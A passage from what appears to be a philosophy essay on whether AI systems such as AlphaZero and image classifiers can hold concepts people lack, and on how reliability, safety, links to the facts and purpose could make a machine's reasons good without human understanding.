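for some threshold $c$. If propositions are ways the world could be, then people can already express "this position has K", and the last row of the table is empty for every feature that a network computes from its input. If propositions are built from concepts, the formula is not enough, because a person can write it out without having any idea of what K-positions have in common.

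The possible-worlds view has trouble with chess, however. If White can force a win from a position, this follows from the position and the rules, so it is true in every possible world, as is 2 + 2 = 4. The view treats the two claims as the same proposition, which implies that anyone who knows that 2 + 2 = 4 also knows that White can force a win. Defenders usually reply that the player does not know that the sentence "White can force a win here" expresses a truth. But that reply makes knowledge depend on how a thinker represents the position, which is where AlphaZero and the grandmasters differ. The concept-based view therefore seems better for chess, though either view can account for the feathers case.

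### Davidson and Nagel

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that talk of radically different concepts makes little sense. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) assumes that two groups have different systems of concepts only if neither can translate the other's language. To recognise an untranslatable language, we would need a way to tell that something is a language without translating it. One proposed test is whether it organises the world, but people can only organise things that have parts. Someone can organise a closet by tidying the shoes and shirts in it, but can't organise the closet itself and leave its contents alone. A language that organises shoes and shirts already has a lot in common with ours.

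Another suggestion is that a language fits the evidence. Fitting all possible evidence is just being true, so an alien language would have to be largely true but untranslatable. Davidson argues that we cannot understand truth in a foreign language apart from translation. We understand what makes "Schnee ist weiß" true by saying that it is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" is a translation of the German sentence.

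This argument does not rule out K. AlphaZero's chess has the same board, pieces, legal moves and results as human chess, and Davidson accepts that one language can have a predicate with no match in another, as long as most of the rest translates. But he points out that such local gaps can be hard to identify. Suppose a friend sees a ketch and calls it a "yawl", a slightly different type of sailing boat. The friend may have mistaken the boat or may use the word differently, and no general principle settles every case. Similarly, if AlphaZero treats a king as safe where grandmasters think it exposed, researchers could say that the network has its own concept, K, or that it has the ordinary concept of king safety and better beliefs about which kings are safe.

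*In defence of a Dogma* (2004) questions Davidson's first step, arguing that different conceptual schemes could exist even if every language were translatable.

Thomas Nagel disagreed with Davidson more fundamentally, arguing in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that some facts may lie permanently beyond human concepts. If everyone in the world had a permanent mental age of nine, nobody could understand general relativity, but it would still be true. Anyone there who argued that nothing could be true unless they could understand it would be wrong. Ordinary adults may likewise be unable to understand truths that some cleverer kind of mind could. People with a mental age of nine could also copy out Einstein's equations without understanding them, which is roughly what a person does when writing out the formula for K.

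A follower of Davidson can reply that we understand this story only because we understand relativity, and that nobody can give a similar example of a fact that we ourselves lack the concepts to understand. That is true, but it shows only that we couldn't identify such a fact. It gives no reason to think there are none.

### Contents that a machine might have

The philosophers of language Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever apply these questions to AI in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024). They imagine a community where people have started to die younger. Researchers feed medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else into a program, which finds a crucial factor and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be a known parasite, or it might fit none of our categories, in which case researchers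 would hardly know what kind of thing to look for.

They give two reasons why Davidson's method of interpretation could fail here. First, people might recognise that the program sorts things intelligently but have no category that sorts them the same way. Second, the method works out what speakers mean together with what they believe and want, and a program may have no beliefs or wants.

Where translation fails, Cappelen and Dever suggest two substitutes. People can look for a concept of their own that overlaps with the program's, as a description in words captures part of what a painting shows. Or they can adopt the program's concept under a new word, such as "gloobish". The easy way is to define "gloobish" as "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes", but this gives people a word and little understanding. Someone could equally define "iliadic" as whatever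 the opening of the *Iliad* means in Greek, and would know no more Greek than before. Calling the chess feature K is a definition of this kind.

Ideally "gloobish" would mean the property itself, just as a patient who knows little about arthritis still uses the word to mean the disease that doctors have identified. Cappelen and Dever are unsure whether this is possible. People borrow meanings from experts partly because they think the experts know more, and a program may not be capable of knowing anything.

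Some imagined contents are much stranger than K. In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund distinguishes odd predicates like "grue" from languages whose sentences contain no names or predicates, and from languages whose nearest equivalent to a sentence is neither true nor false. K is like "grue", and Eklund would not call a language alien just for containing it. Contents that are neither true nor false can't be examples of unreachable knowledge, or of the unreachable facts Nagel had in mind, because knowledge and facts must be true.

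### Whether the network believes anything

On the usual accounts, knowing something requires believing it, and many philosophers doubt that AI systems have beliefs. Cappelen and Dever expect present systems to have "states only analogically like beliefs". Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. Their argument concerns sentences, but AlphaZero's rating of a position is a number that training has tied to game results, so it can carry information as a thermometer reading does, whether or not anyone intended anything by it.

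Chalmers avoids much of this dispute by defining a broader kind of attitude that doesn't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70. He proposes that researchers build "thought logs" for AI systems. His example log for a chess program includes a judgement, with a probability of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win. He allows that some entries might need new notation because no human sentence expresses them.

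The broader definition makes it easier for a network to count as knowing something, but it also weakens the claim. "AlphaZero knows that White is winning" then means roughly that AlphaZero reliably registers it. Cappelen and Dever mention another option, which is to treat the system's user as the one who knows. This works well for "White can force a win", since a player with good evidence of AlphaZero's reliability can come to know it from the rating. It works less well for K, because the player learns only that the position belongs to a group that AlphaZero has picked out.

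### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose that people and machines build a shared vocabulary. They accept that existing words may be able to describe any machine concept at length, but argue that a short word is far more useful because people can combine it with others, as they combine "house" with "boat".

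They tried this with Gemma, a language model from Google. A language model stores each word as a list of numbers, its embedding. They added a new word $w$ to the vocabulary, froze the rest of the model, and adjusted only the new word's embedding $E_w$:

$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a request containing the new word, $y_c$ and $y_r$ are replies of the desired and undesired kinds, and the error $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model favours $y_c$ over $y_r$. The word comes to mean whatever distinguishes the two kinds of reply in the training data $D$.

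Two of the new words conveyed human concepts to the model. One made Gemma keep to a requested length much more often, and the other made its replies more varied. When Gemma had to guess a secret number from 1 to 9, it normally kept guessing 5 or 7, and had only about a 20% chance of finding the number in 100 guesses. Random guessing would give a 69% chance in ten guesses. Adding the second word to the request raised Gemma's chance sharply.

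Hewitt and colleagues trained a third word to convey a machine's idea to people. They had Gemma score its own replies, then used the highest and lowest scorers to train a word for "good". Asked for an "extremely good" tiramisu recipe in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. Asked for one that was "extremely not good", it refused to give a recipe. Gemma gave the two kinds of reply average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, so the word had captured something about its scoring. People learned from the word that Gemma scores rich language highly and marks refusals down, but this is easy to say in ordinary English.

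In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could explain its new words. They trained words for seven simple kinds of reply, such as flattering or wrong ones, asked Gemma what each word meant, and put the explanation into a request in place of the word. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's ordinary replies and the training examples. Longer explanations, which a stronger model had condensed from Gemma's answers, closed 83%, and the best single-word synonym closed 39%.

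Some synonyms made no sense to people. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of a different model, Gemini, from 37 sentences to 4. English speakers don't use "lack" to mean brevity, as both models do, but brevity itself is a familiar concept.

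The closest match to K in these experiments was a new word for replies to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference reply. People can't perceive this property by reading a text. Gemma produced such replies 67% of the time when asked with the new word, and 28% of the time when given examples instead. The researchers could therefore ask for the property and use Gemini to check whether a reply had it. They had "gloobish" in the weak sense of having a precise definition and a working test.

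These results don't make a non-human concept human, since people typed the words but only the model learned them. For K to become a human concept, players would have to recognise it in new positions without the network's help and use it in their own reasoning. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles may have partly done this. If players learned K, it would stop being non-human, since that label describes only what people can do at a certain time.

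Players might instead learn something close to K. Suppose a player's judgments match the network's on 90% of new positions. The other 10% might be mistakes about K or correct uses of a slightly different concept, as in the yawl problem. If the player's version predicts wins as well as K does, there is little reason to call the differences mistakes.

### What researchers would have to show

To say that AlphaZero knows that a position has K, researchers would first need evidence that the network represents K and uses it. Chalmers describes an experiment with the board game Othello in which researchers trained simple classifiers to read the state of the board from a network's internal activity. They then changed the activity that stood for a black piece on one square so that it stood for a white piece, and the network's moves changed to suit a white piece there. To test for K in the same way,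 researchers would artificially raise K's score and check whether AlphaZero's rating and choice of move change as they do in positions that really have K.

Finding a concept in a model also doesn't show which proposition the model is representing. Chalmers points out that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, AlphaZero evaluates many positions that are not on the board, so activity for K might concern the present position or one three moves ahead.

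AlphaZero learned to predict the results of games against itself, so when it rates White as winning, the rating may mean that White can force a win, or only that White usually wins when AlphaZero plays both sides. Endgames could help to separate these readings, because computers have worked out the result of perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces. If AlphaZero regularly fails to win a position that perfect play would win, and its rating predicts those failures, that supports the second reading. To know either proposition, the network would also have to be right for reasons other than luck, which philosophers express as the safety condition.

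Researchers would then have to show that K is new. They could try to reproduce K's score from king safety, mobility and other known concepts. If a short combination of these works on new positions, K is a human idea that had no name. Showing that people could never learn K would be much harder, since a failed attempt might only mean that K was taught badly. The most convincing evidence would be that the concept's shortest definition is too long for one person to read. Someone who read 120,000 words a day for 50 years would read about 2.2 billion words, so the definition would have to be longer than that.

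People can check many of the network's claims without understanding K. They can test "White can force a win" by playing the position out, searching it with other programs or, late in the game, looking up the answer. They can also test whether K matters by comparing positions that look equally good by every known measure. Suppose, as an invented example, that White wins 620 of 1,000 such positions with K and 500 of 1,000 without it. The gap is more than five times its standard error, which would show that K helps predict wins in a way the known measures miss. To run this test, people need to know only which positions have K, and they can use the network to identify them.

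K is by definition whatever the network's formula picks out, so the network can't be wrong that a position has K, and there is nothing to check. But it can be wrong when its feature is supposed to stand for something outside itself, like the factor that shortens lives in the example from Cappelen and Dever. Researchers could use the program to predict which town will be affected next, or remove whatever it identifies and see whether people live longer. If the predictions kept coming true, that would be good evidence that the program had found something real. But several different claims about the factor could imply the same predictions, so the researchers might know that the program was right about something without knowing what.

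## What makes a reason good if it need not be human

People can sometimes check that a network's answer is true without understanding the feature behind it. But a true answer can rest on bad grounds, as when someone reads the right time from a stopped clock, so something besides truth must separate good grounds from bad ones. Philosophers have made at least four proposals that do not depend on what people can see or name. Grounds might be good because they usually lead to true answers, because the answer could not easily have been false, because they are connected to the facts, or because they serve a purpose well.

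### How often the answers are true

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, started from beliefs that nearly everyone would call unjustified, such as those formed by wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalisation. These processes often lead to error, whereas perception, memory and careful reasoning mostly lead to truth. He concluded that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Justification comes in degrees, so someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away is better justified in believing it is a goat than someone who glimpsed it in the distance. On this view, the believer need not know why the process works, so a doctor could be justified in believing the output of a reliable network that uses features no doctor can see.

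Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this idea to computer simulations, which take far too many steps to check one by one. Their version, computational reliabilism, relies on evidence of reliability from outside the steps. Researchers can check that the program solves its equations correctly, compare its results with measurements, see whether differently built models agree, review how well the same methods worked in the past, and draw on experts' knowledge. Durán and Formanek also want reasons to trust this evidence, since a simulation that starts from random numbers can be no better than its random number generator. They leave open where this chain of reasons ends.

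Goldman himself saw the main difficulty, which philosophers now call the generality problem. Reliability is measured for a type of process, but the process behind any belief belongs to many types at once. The classifier that told 3s from 7s, for example, was nearly always right on ordinary digits and nearly always wrong on altered ones. On any single image, it is either always right or always wrong. Goldman thought people group processes broadly, but he could not state the rule they follow.

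He also imagined a kindly demon who makes wishes come true, so that wishful thinking becomes reliable. One reply he considered is to judge a process only by how it performs when nobody is manipulating the environment. For classifiers, that reply would excuse every failure an attacker causes, but not failures caused by a new scanner.

A model can also be accurate when its grounds seem plainly bad. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs. It separated "criminals" from "non-criminals" by their faces with an AUC of 0.954. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not just memorised the photographs. Durán argues that nobody is justified in calling someone a criminal on this basis, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions,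 and the network has no connection with what researchers know about either.

He seems right about the case, but it fits awkwardly with an account based on reliability. Durán counts a connection to established science as one sign that a program is reliable. But a program could lack that connection and still match its labels nearly every time, so the connection is a separate requirement.

### How easily the answer could have been false

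The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a method's reliability across all its uses from its reliability in situations close to the one in question. The safety condition concerns the second kind, and a belief meets it if the belief is true in all similar situations in which the person would hold it. In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) argues that people should trust a classifier only if its answers can give them knowledge, and that knowledge requires safety.

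The Blue Bus case shows why reliability might not be enough. A bus causes a crash, and the only evidence of whose bus it was is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the city's buses. A court that always blamed the company with the most buses would be right more often than not. Yet most people would say the court doesn't know who caused this crash, because the evidence would have been the same if another company's bus had caused it.

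A network that predicts pneumonia from the metal token in the corner of an X-ray is in the same position. The token shows that the image came from a hospital where a third of the X-rays show pneumonia, and it would look the same if this patient's lungs were healthy. An even simpler case is a program that tells every patient they do not have a certain disease. If 2% of patients have it, the program is right 98% of the time without examining anyone.

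Whether an answer is safe depends on where people use the classifier. Suppose a Covid classifier flags every patient with Covid and every patient with SARS, a related disease. In a hospital with 100 Covid patients and one SARS patient, about 1% of the alerts are wrong. In a hospital with 100 Covid patients and 50 SARS patients, a third are. On Vandenburgh's account, even the correct alerts in the second hospital don't give knowledge, because any flagged patient could easily have had SARS.

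Vandenburgh treats attackers the same way. Someone could dress up a mule as a zebra, but visitors to an ordinary zoo still know that they are looking at zebras. Likewise, a network that an attacker could fool can still give knowledge if an attack is unlikely. Hospitals could make attacks unlikely by controlling who can change the image files, without changing the network. So a fragile feature can be a good reason in a secure archive and a bad one on social media, where people have a motive to alter pictures.

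Safety is also less demanding than it may sound, because an irrelevant feature may affect a network's calculations without making its answers unsafe. Vandenburgh gives the example of a model that has to report whether $x$ is 0 or 1. It calculates

$$z = x + 0.3\,xy$$

and answers "1" if $z$ is above 0.5, where $y$ is an irrelevant quantity that is also 0 or 1. If $x$ is 0, then $z$ is 0. If $x$ is 1, then $z$ is 1 or 1.3. A heatmap would rightly show that $y$ affected the calculation, but $y$ can never change the answer.

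Safety is hard to apply because it depends on which situations are similar, and counting pixels does not settle that. If a patient stands a few centimetres to the left, almost every pixel of the X-ray may change, although the situation is nearly the same. If a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, the network receives the same pixels in a very different situation. Vandenburgh accepts that there is no technical measure of similarity yet and relies on judgements about cases.

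Chess and mathematics raise another problem. If White can force a win, that is necessarily true, so even a lucky guess that White can win would count as safe. Goldman gives a similar example of a man called Nelson, whose confused reasoning leads him to believe a complicated mathematical truth. The obvious fix is to ask whether the same way of thinking would go wrong in similar positions, but that requires a way to decide which positions are similar.

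### What connects the feature to the facts

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, asks what researchers need before a model can help them understand the world. Her simplest example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coins sit on a board, and a coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated, which shows that mild preferences could segregate a city. To show that they did so in a real city, researchers need evidence that people move house for this reason. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

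She then compares three neural networks whose inner workings are equally hard to follow. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles, and doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. Another predicts diseases from medical records, but it did badly on diabetes without complications, which its makers attributed to routine screening. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.

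The third network guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures of each person, it had an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its makers took these results as support for a theory that hormones before birth shape both the face and sexual orientation. But the network also picked up grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with hormones.

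Sullivan writes about understanding, but the idea can be extended to reasons. A feature would be a good reason for an answer if it were connected with what makes the answer true, and people would be entitled to rely on it once they had evidence of the connection. This explains what is wrong with the criminal faces and the metal token without reference to human eyesight.

One worry is that judging a reason still depends on human knowledge. The skin cancer network does well partly because doctors already study moles, and a feature unlike anything in medicine would start without that support. This disadvantage need not be permanent, because researchers can collect new evidence, as they did when they measured the branching of retinal vessels in new patients.

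Researchers also disagree about how much evidence to require. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, objects that networks are grounded in data, but that researchers usually don't know the causal mechanism behind the pattern. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that many incompatible mechanisms can fit the same observations almost equally well, so accurate prediction cannot show which one is at work. Requiring a known mechanism would therefore exclude many features that people have good evidence to trust. For example, sex differences in retinal vessels held up on new photographs even though the researchers had measured them without explaining them.

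### What the answer is for

Being easy for people to understand is only one virtue of an explanation. Buckner lists others, including precision, factual accuracy, fit with background theory and independence from background conditions. A feature that people cannot understand might do well on all of these, and scientists could accept the loss of intelligibility in exchange. In protein folding, for example, biologists had models that were elegant once understood, but AlphaFold beat the best of them on 40 of 43 test proteins on its first attempt.

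This account doesn't settle how much precision makes up for how much lost understanding, and a research team and a hospital may reasonably decide that differently. Purposes can also be bad. If the aim is to publish a high score on a test set, the metal token counts as an excellent feature. People can use a purpose to work out which qualities to look for in a feature, but they still need some other test to find out whether the feature has them.

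The table applies the four accounts to a faint pixel pattern, one of the AlphaZero ideas that grandmasters studied, and the hospital token.

| Account | Faint pattern that predicts "cat" | AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre | Token that predicts pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Good on photographs of the usual kind, bad on altered ones and often on degraded ones | Good, judging by AlphaZero's search | Good on X-rays pooled from the two hospitals, useless within either |
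| Safety | Good if attacks are unlikely and the camera stays the same | Good if the same thinking works in similar positions | Bad, since a healthy patient there would have the same token |
| Link to the facts | Good if the pattern is a trace of whiskers, bad if it comes from the camera | Good, since players can follow the moves to the result | Bad, since the token has no connection with the patient's lungs |
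| Purpose | Good for sorting old photographs, bad for a security system | Good for winning games | Bad for diagnosis, good for tracing an X-ray's origin |

The chess column would be the same even if all four grandmasters had failed to learn the manoeuvre. The faint pattern is harder to judge because the verdict under each account changes with the conditions. We can't tell whether it is a good reason without knowing where the pictures come from and who might tamper with them.

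### Labels that people decide

The best defence of the human standard starts from the fact that people labelled most collections of photographs by looking at them. If "cat" means "a picture in which people see a cat", then human vision determines whether the label is true. A slightly altered photograph that still looks like a cat is by definition a picture of a cat, and a network that calls it a dog is wrong, even if the feature it relied on predicts correctly on other photographs.

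This defence works best for drawings and computer-generated pictures, because there is no real animal to check the label against. For a photograph, "cat" could instead mean the animal that stood in front of the camera. People are good at recognising that animal, but their opinion does not determine what it was.

The defence fails for proteins and chess. A protein's shape does not depend on what biologists expect, and laboratories can measure it. People invented the rules of chess, but the rules alone determine whether White can force a win.

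Even when people decide the label, good evidence for it need not be evidence that people use. A jury decides who wins a song contest, but the betting odds may be excellent evidence of who will win even though the jury never looks at them. Similarly, a faint pattern in a picture can be good evidence that people would label the picture a cat, as long as nobody alters the picture so that the pattern no longer matches the label people would give.

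People also disagree about labels. Durán mentions communities that regard blood transfusion as harmful and would count anyone who has had one as unhealthy. A program with a single definition of "health" applies it to everyone. In the study of faces, "criminal" meant that a person was wanted or had been convicted, which depends on decisions by police and courts. A network that predicts those decisions accurately can still be unreliable at identifying who has committed a crime.

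### Decisions that someone must answer for

Another argument for human reasons is moral rather than evidential. Smart, James and colleagues (2020) accept in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* that a reliable network can justify a belief. An expert birdwatcher can recognise a flycatcher without being able to explain how, and they see no reason to ask more of a network that identifies birds. But they think that decisions with serious consequences for people also need a moral justification, which requires that the person affected can challenge the decision and that someone is responsible for it.

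Smart and colleagues use the example of COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely prisoners are to commit another crime. A prisoner cannot argue with the score or give the program new information that might lower it. They recommend surrounding the program with human procedures that let people contest its output and hold its designers and users to account. They do not think explaining the program's inner workings would solve the problem.

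*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) argues that a doctor who cannot explain why a model recommends one decision over another has reason to doubt that the decision is justified.

These are good arguments for letting people check decisions, but they do not show that every feature has to be one that people could use. A driver can contest a speed camera's reading by asking for its calibration records, without being able to sense radar. But an unfamiliar feature does make some challenges impossible. If nobody can describe the pattern behind a risk score, a prisoner cannot show that the pattern is misleading in their case. So when two models are about equally accurate and the decision affects someone's freedom or health, there is good reason to prefer the model whose features people can discuss. Being able to discuss the features makes the model easier to challenge, but it does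 not make the features better evidence.

### The charge of bias

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers often judge machines by human standards without justifying the choice. One form of this bias, which they call mechanistic chauvinism, is to assume that a model lacks real competence whenever it solves a problem differently from people. Suppose one model answers addition problems by looking them up in a table, and another has learned a general method that no person uses. The general method works on new sums, where the table fails, and Millière and Rathkopf see no reason to consider the second model less competent because its method is unfamiliar.

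A bad test score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks a good method. Researchers trained a small network on addition in which the numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. It developed a general method but kept doing badly on new sums until the answers it had memorised earlier faded.

One reply is that human thinking is the only undisputed example of thinking with language, so it is the only standard available. Millière and Rathkopf agree that researchers have to start from human abilities, but they treat these as a guide to what to look for, not as a requirement. They also cite Buckner's point that anthropocentric bias does not correct the opposite mistake of seeing human qualities in machines that lack them.

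The charge is fair against anyone who rejects a feature only because people do not use it. It is not a defense of the metal token, which fails tests that do not depend on what people use. It is only a partial defense of fragile features, because Millière and Rathkopf's own standard is that a strategy should be robust and general. Many fragile features are general to the extent that they work on new photographs, but they are not robust.

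### A proof too long to read

Mathematics already has a standard for good reasons that does not require a person to follow them. As Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities around Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

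In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports computer checks that confirmed both the 17-million-line proof and a 76,000-line version that appeared five days later. At five seconds a line, eight hours a day, a person would need about eight years to read the first and two weeks to read the second. Durán and Formanek call a justification surveyable if it is finite and can be checked in a finite time, and they note that this depends on who is checking. The long proof is surveyable for a computer but hardly for a person. They also point out that mathematicians have always relied on methods that go beyond what anyone can inspect, such as induction, which they use because nobody can test a claim on every whole number.

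Finding a proof and checking it are separate jobs. An AI model might find a step through a pattern that no mathematician would recognise, and the proof could still be valid, because the checking program tests only whether each step follows from what came before. People have to accept the basic assumptions, trust the program, and make sure that the final statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, but that is far less material to examine than the proof itself.

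Classifiers have no equivalent because a proof needs an exact statement, and nobody has written down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a cat. Narrower claims can be proved. In the earlier example of a classifier that adds up 100,000 weighted inputs, imperceptible changes could move the total by at most 7. If an image's total is 8 above the threshold, we know without testing every such change that none can alter the answer, though the answer may still be wrong.

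Durán and Formanek distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks that a program correctly carries out the mathematics its designers intended, which a proof can sometimes establish. Validation checks that the results match the world, which takes measurements because no proof can rule out changes such as a hospital buying a different scanner.

The closest thing to a proof checker for a classifier is an independent way of finding out the answer, such as a laboratory measurement of a protein's shape, a biopsy of a tumour, or, for some chess endgames, a complete calculation of perfect play. Apart from the endgame calculations, these methods check one answer at a time and do not show how the classifier will do on cases that nobody has measured. For a picture of a cat, the check is usually a person looking at it, which is one reason the human standard seems so natural for images.

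### Conditions for a standard that is not human

An account of good reasons that applies equally to people and machines would need to do five things, each of which requires people to make a choice.

1. State the claim, and say what makes it true apart from the model's output. People choose the question. They might want to know which animal stood in front of the camera or what most viewers would see in the picture, and a feature can be good evidence for one and poor evidence for the other.
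2. Name the range of cases in which the feature should work, and check that it is stable across them. People choose the range, and they should state it, which Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely do.
3. Ask whether the answer could easily have been false in the case at hand. That includes falsehood caused by an attacker, if someone has a motive to attack. People decide how likely an error must be before it counts.
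4. Look for evidence that the feature is connected with what makes the claim true, using data other than those the model learned from. A mechanism would help, but it is not essential, and neither is a description that people can grasp. People decide how much evidence is enough. Sullivan, in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, argues that a greater risk from mistakes calls for stricter tests against the world and for more transparency about the model.
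5. Apply the same tests to human reasons. The decimal point on a prescription is fragile, and a radiologist's rule of thumb may fail at another hospital. People still have to decide what to do when a human reason and a machine's reason both fall short.

Two hospitals could follow this list and disagree about whether to use the same network. One might accept an error in every hundred alerts, while the other, where a false alarm leads to surgery, might accept only one in a thousand. They could still agree about how often the network is wrong and for which patients, and neither would need to know whether its doctors can see the feature the network uses.
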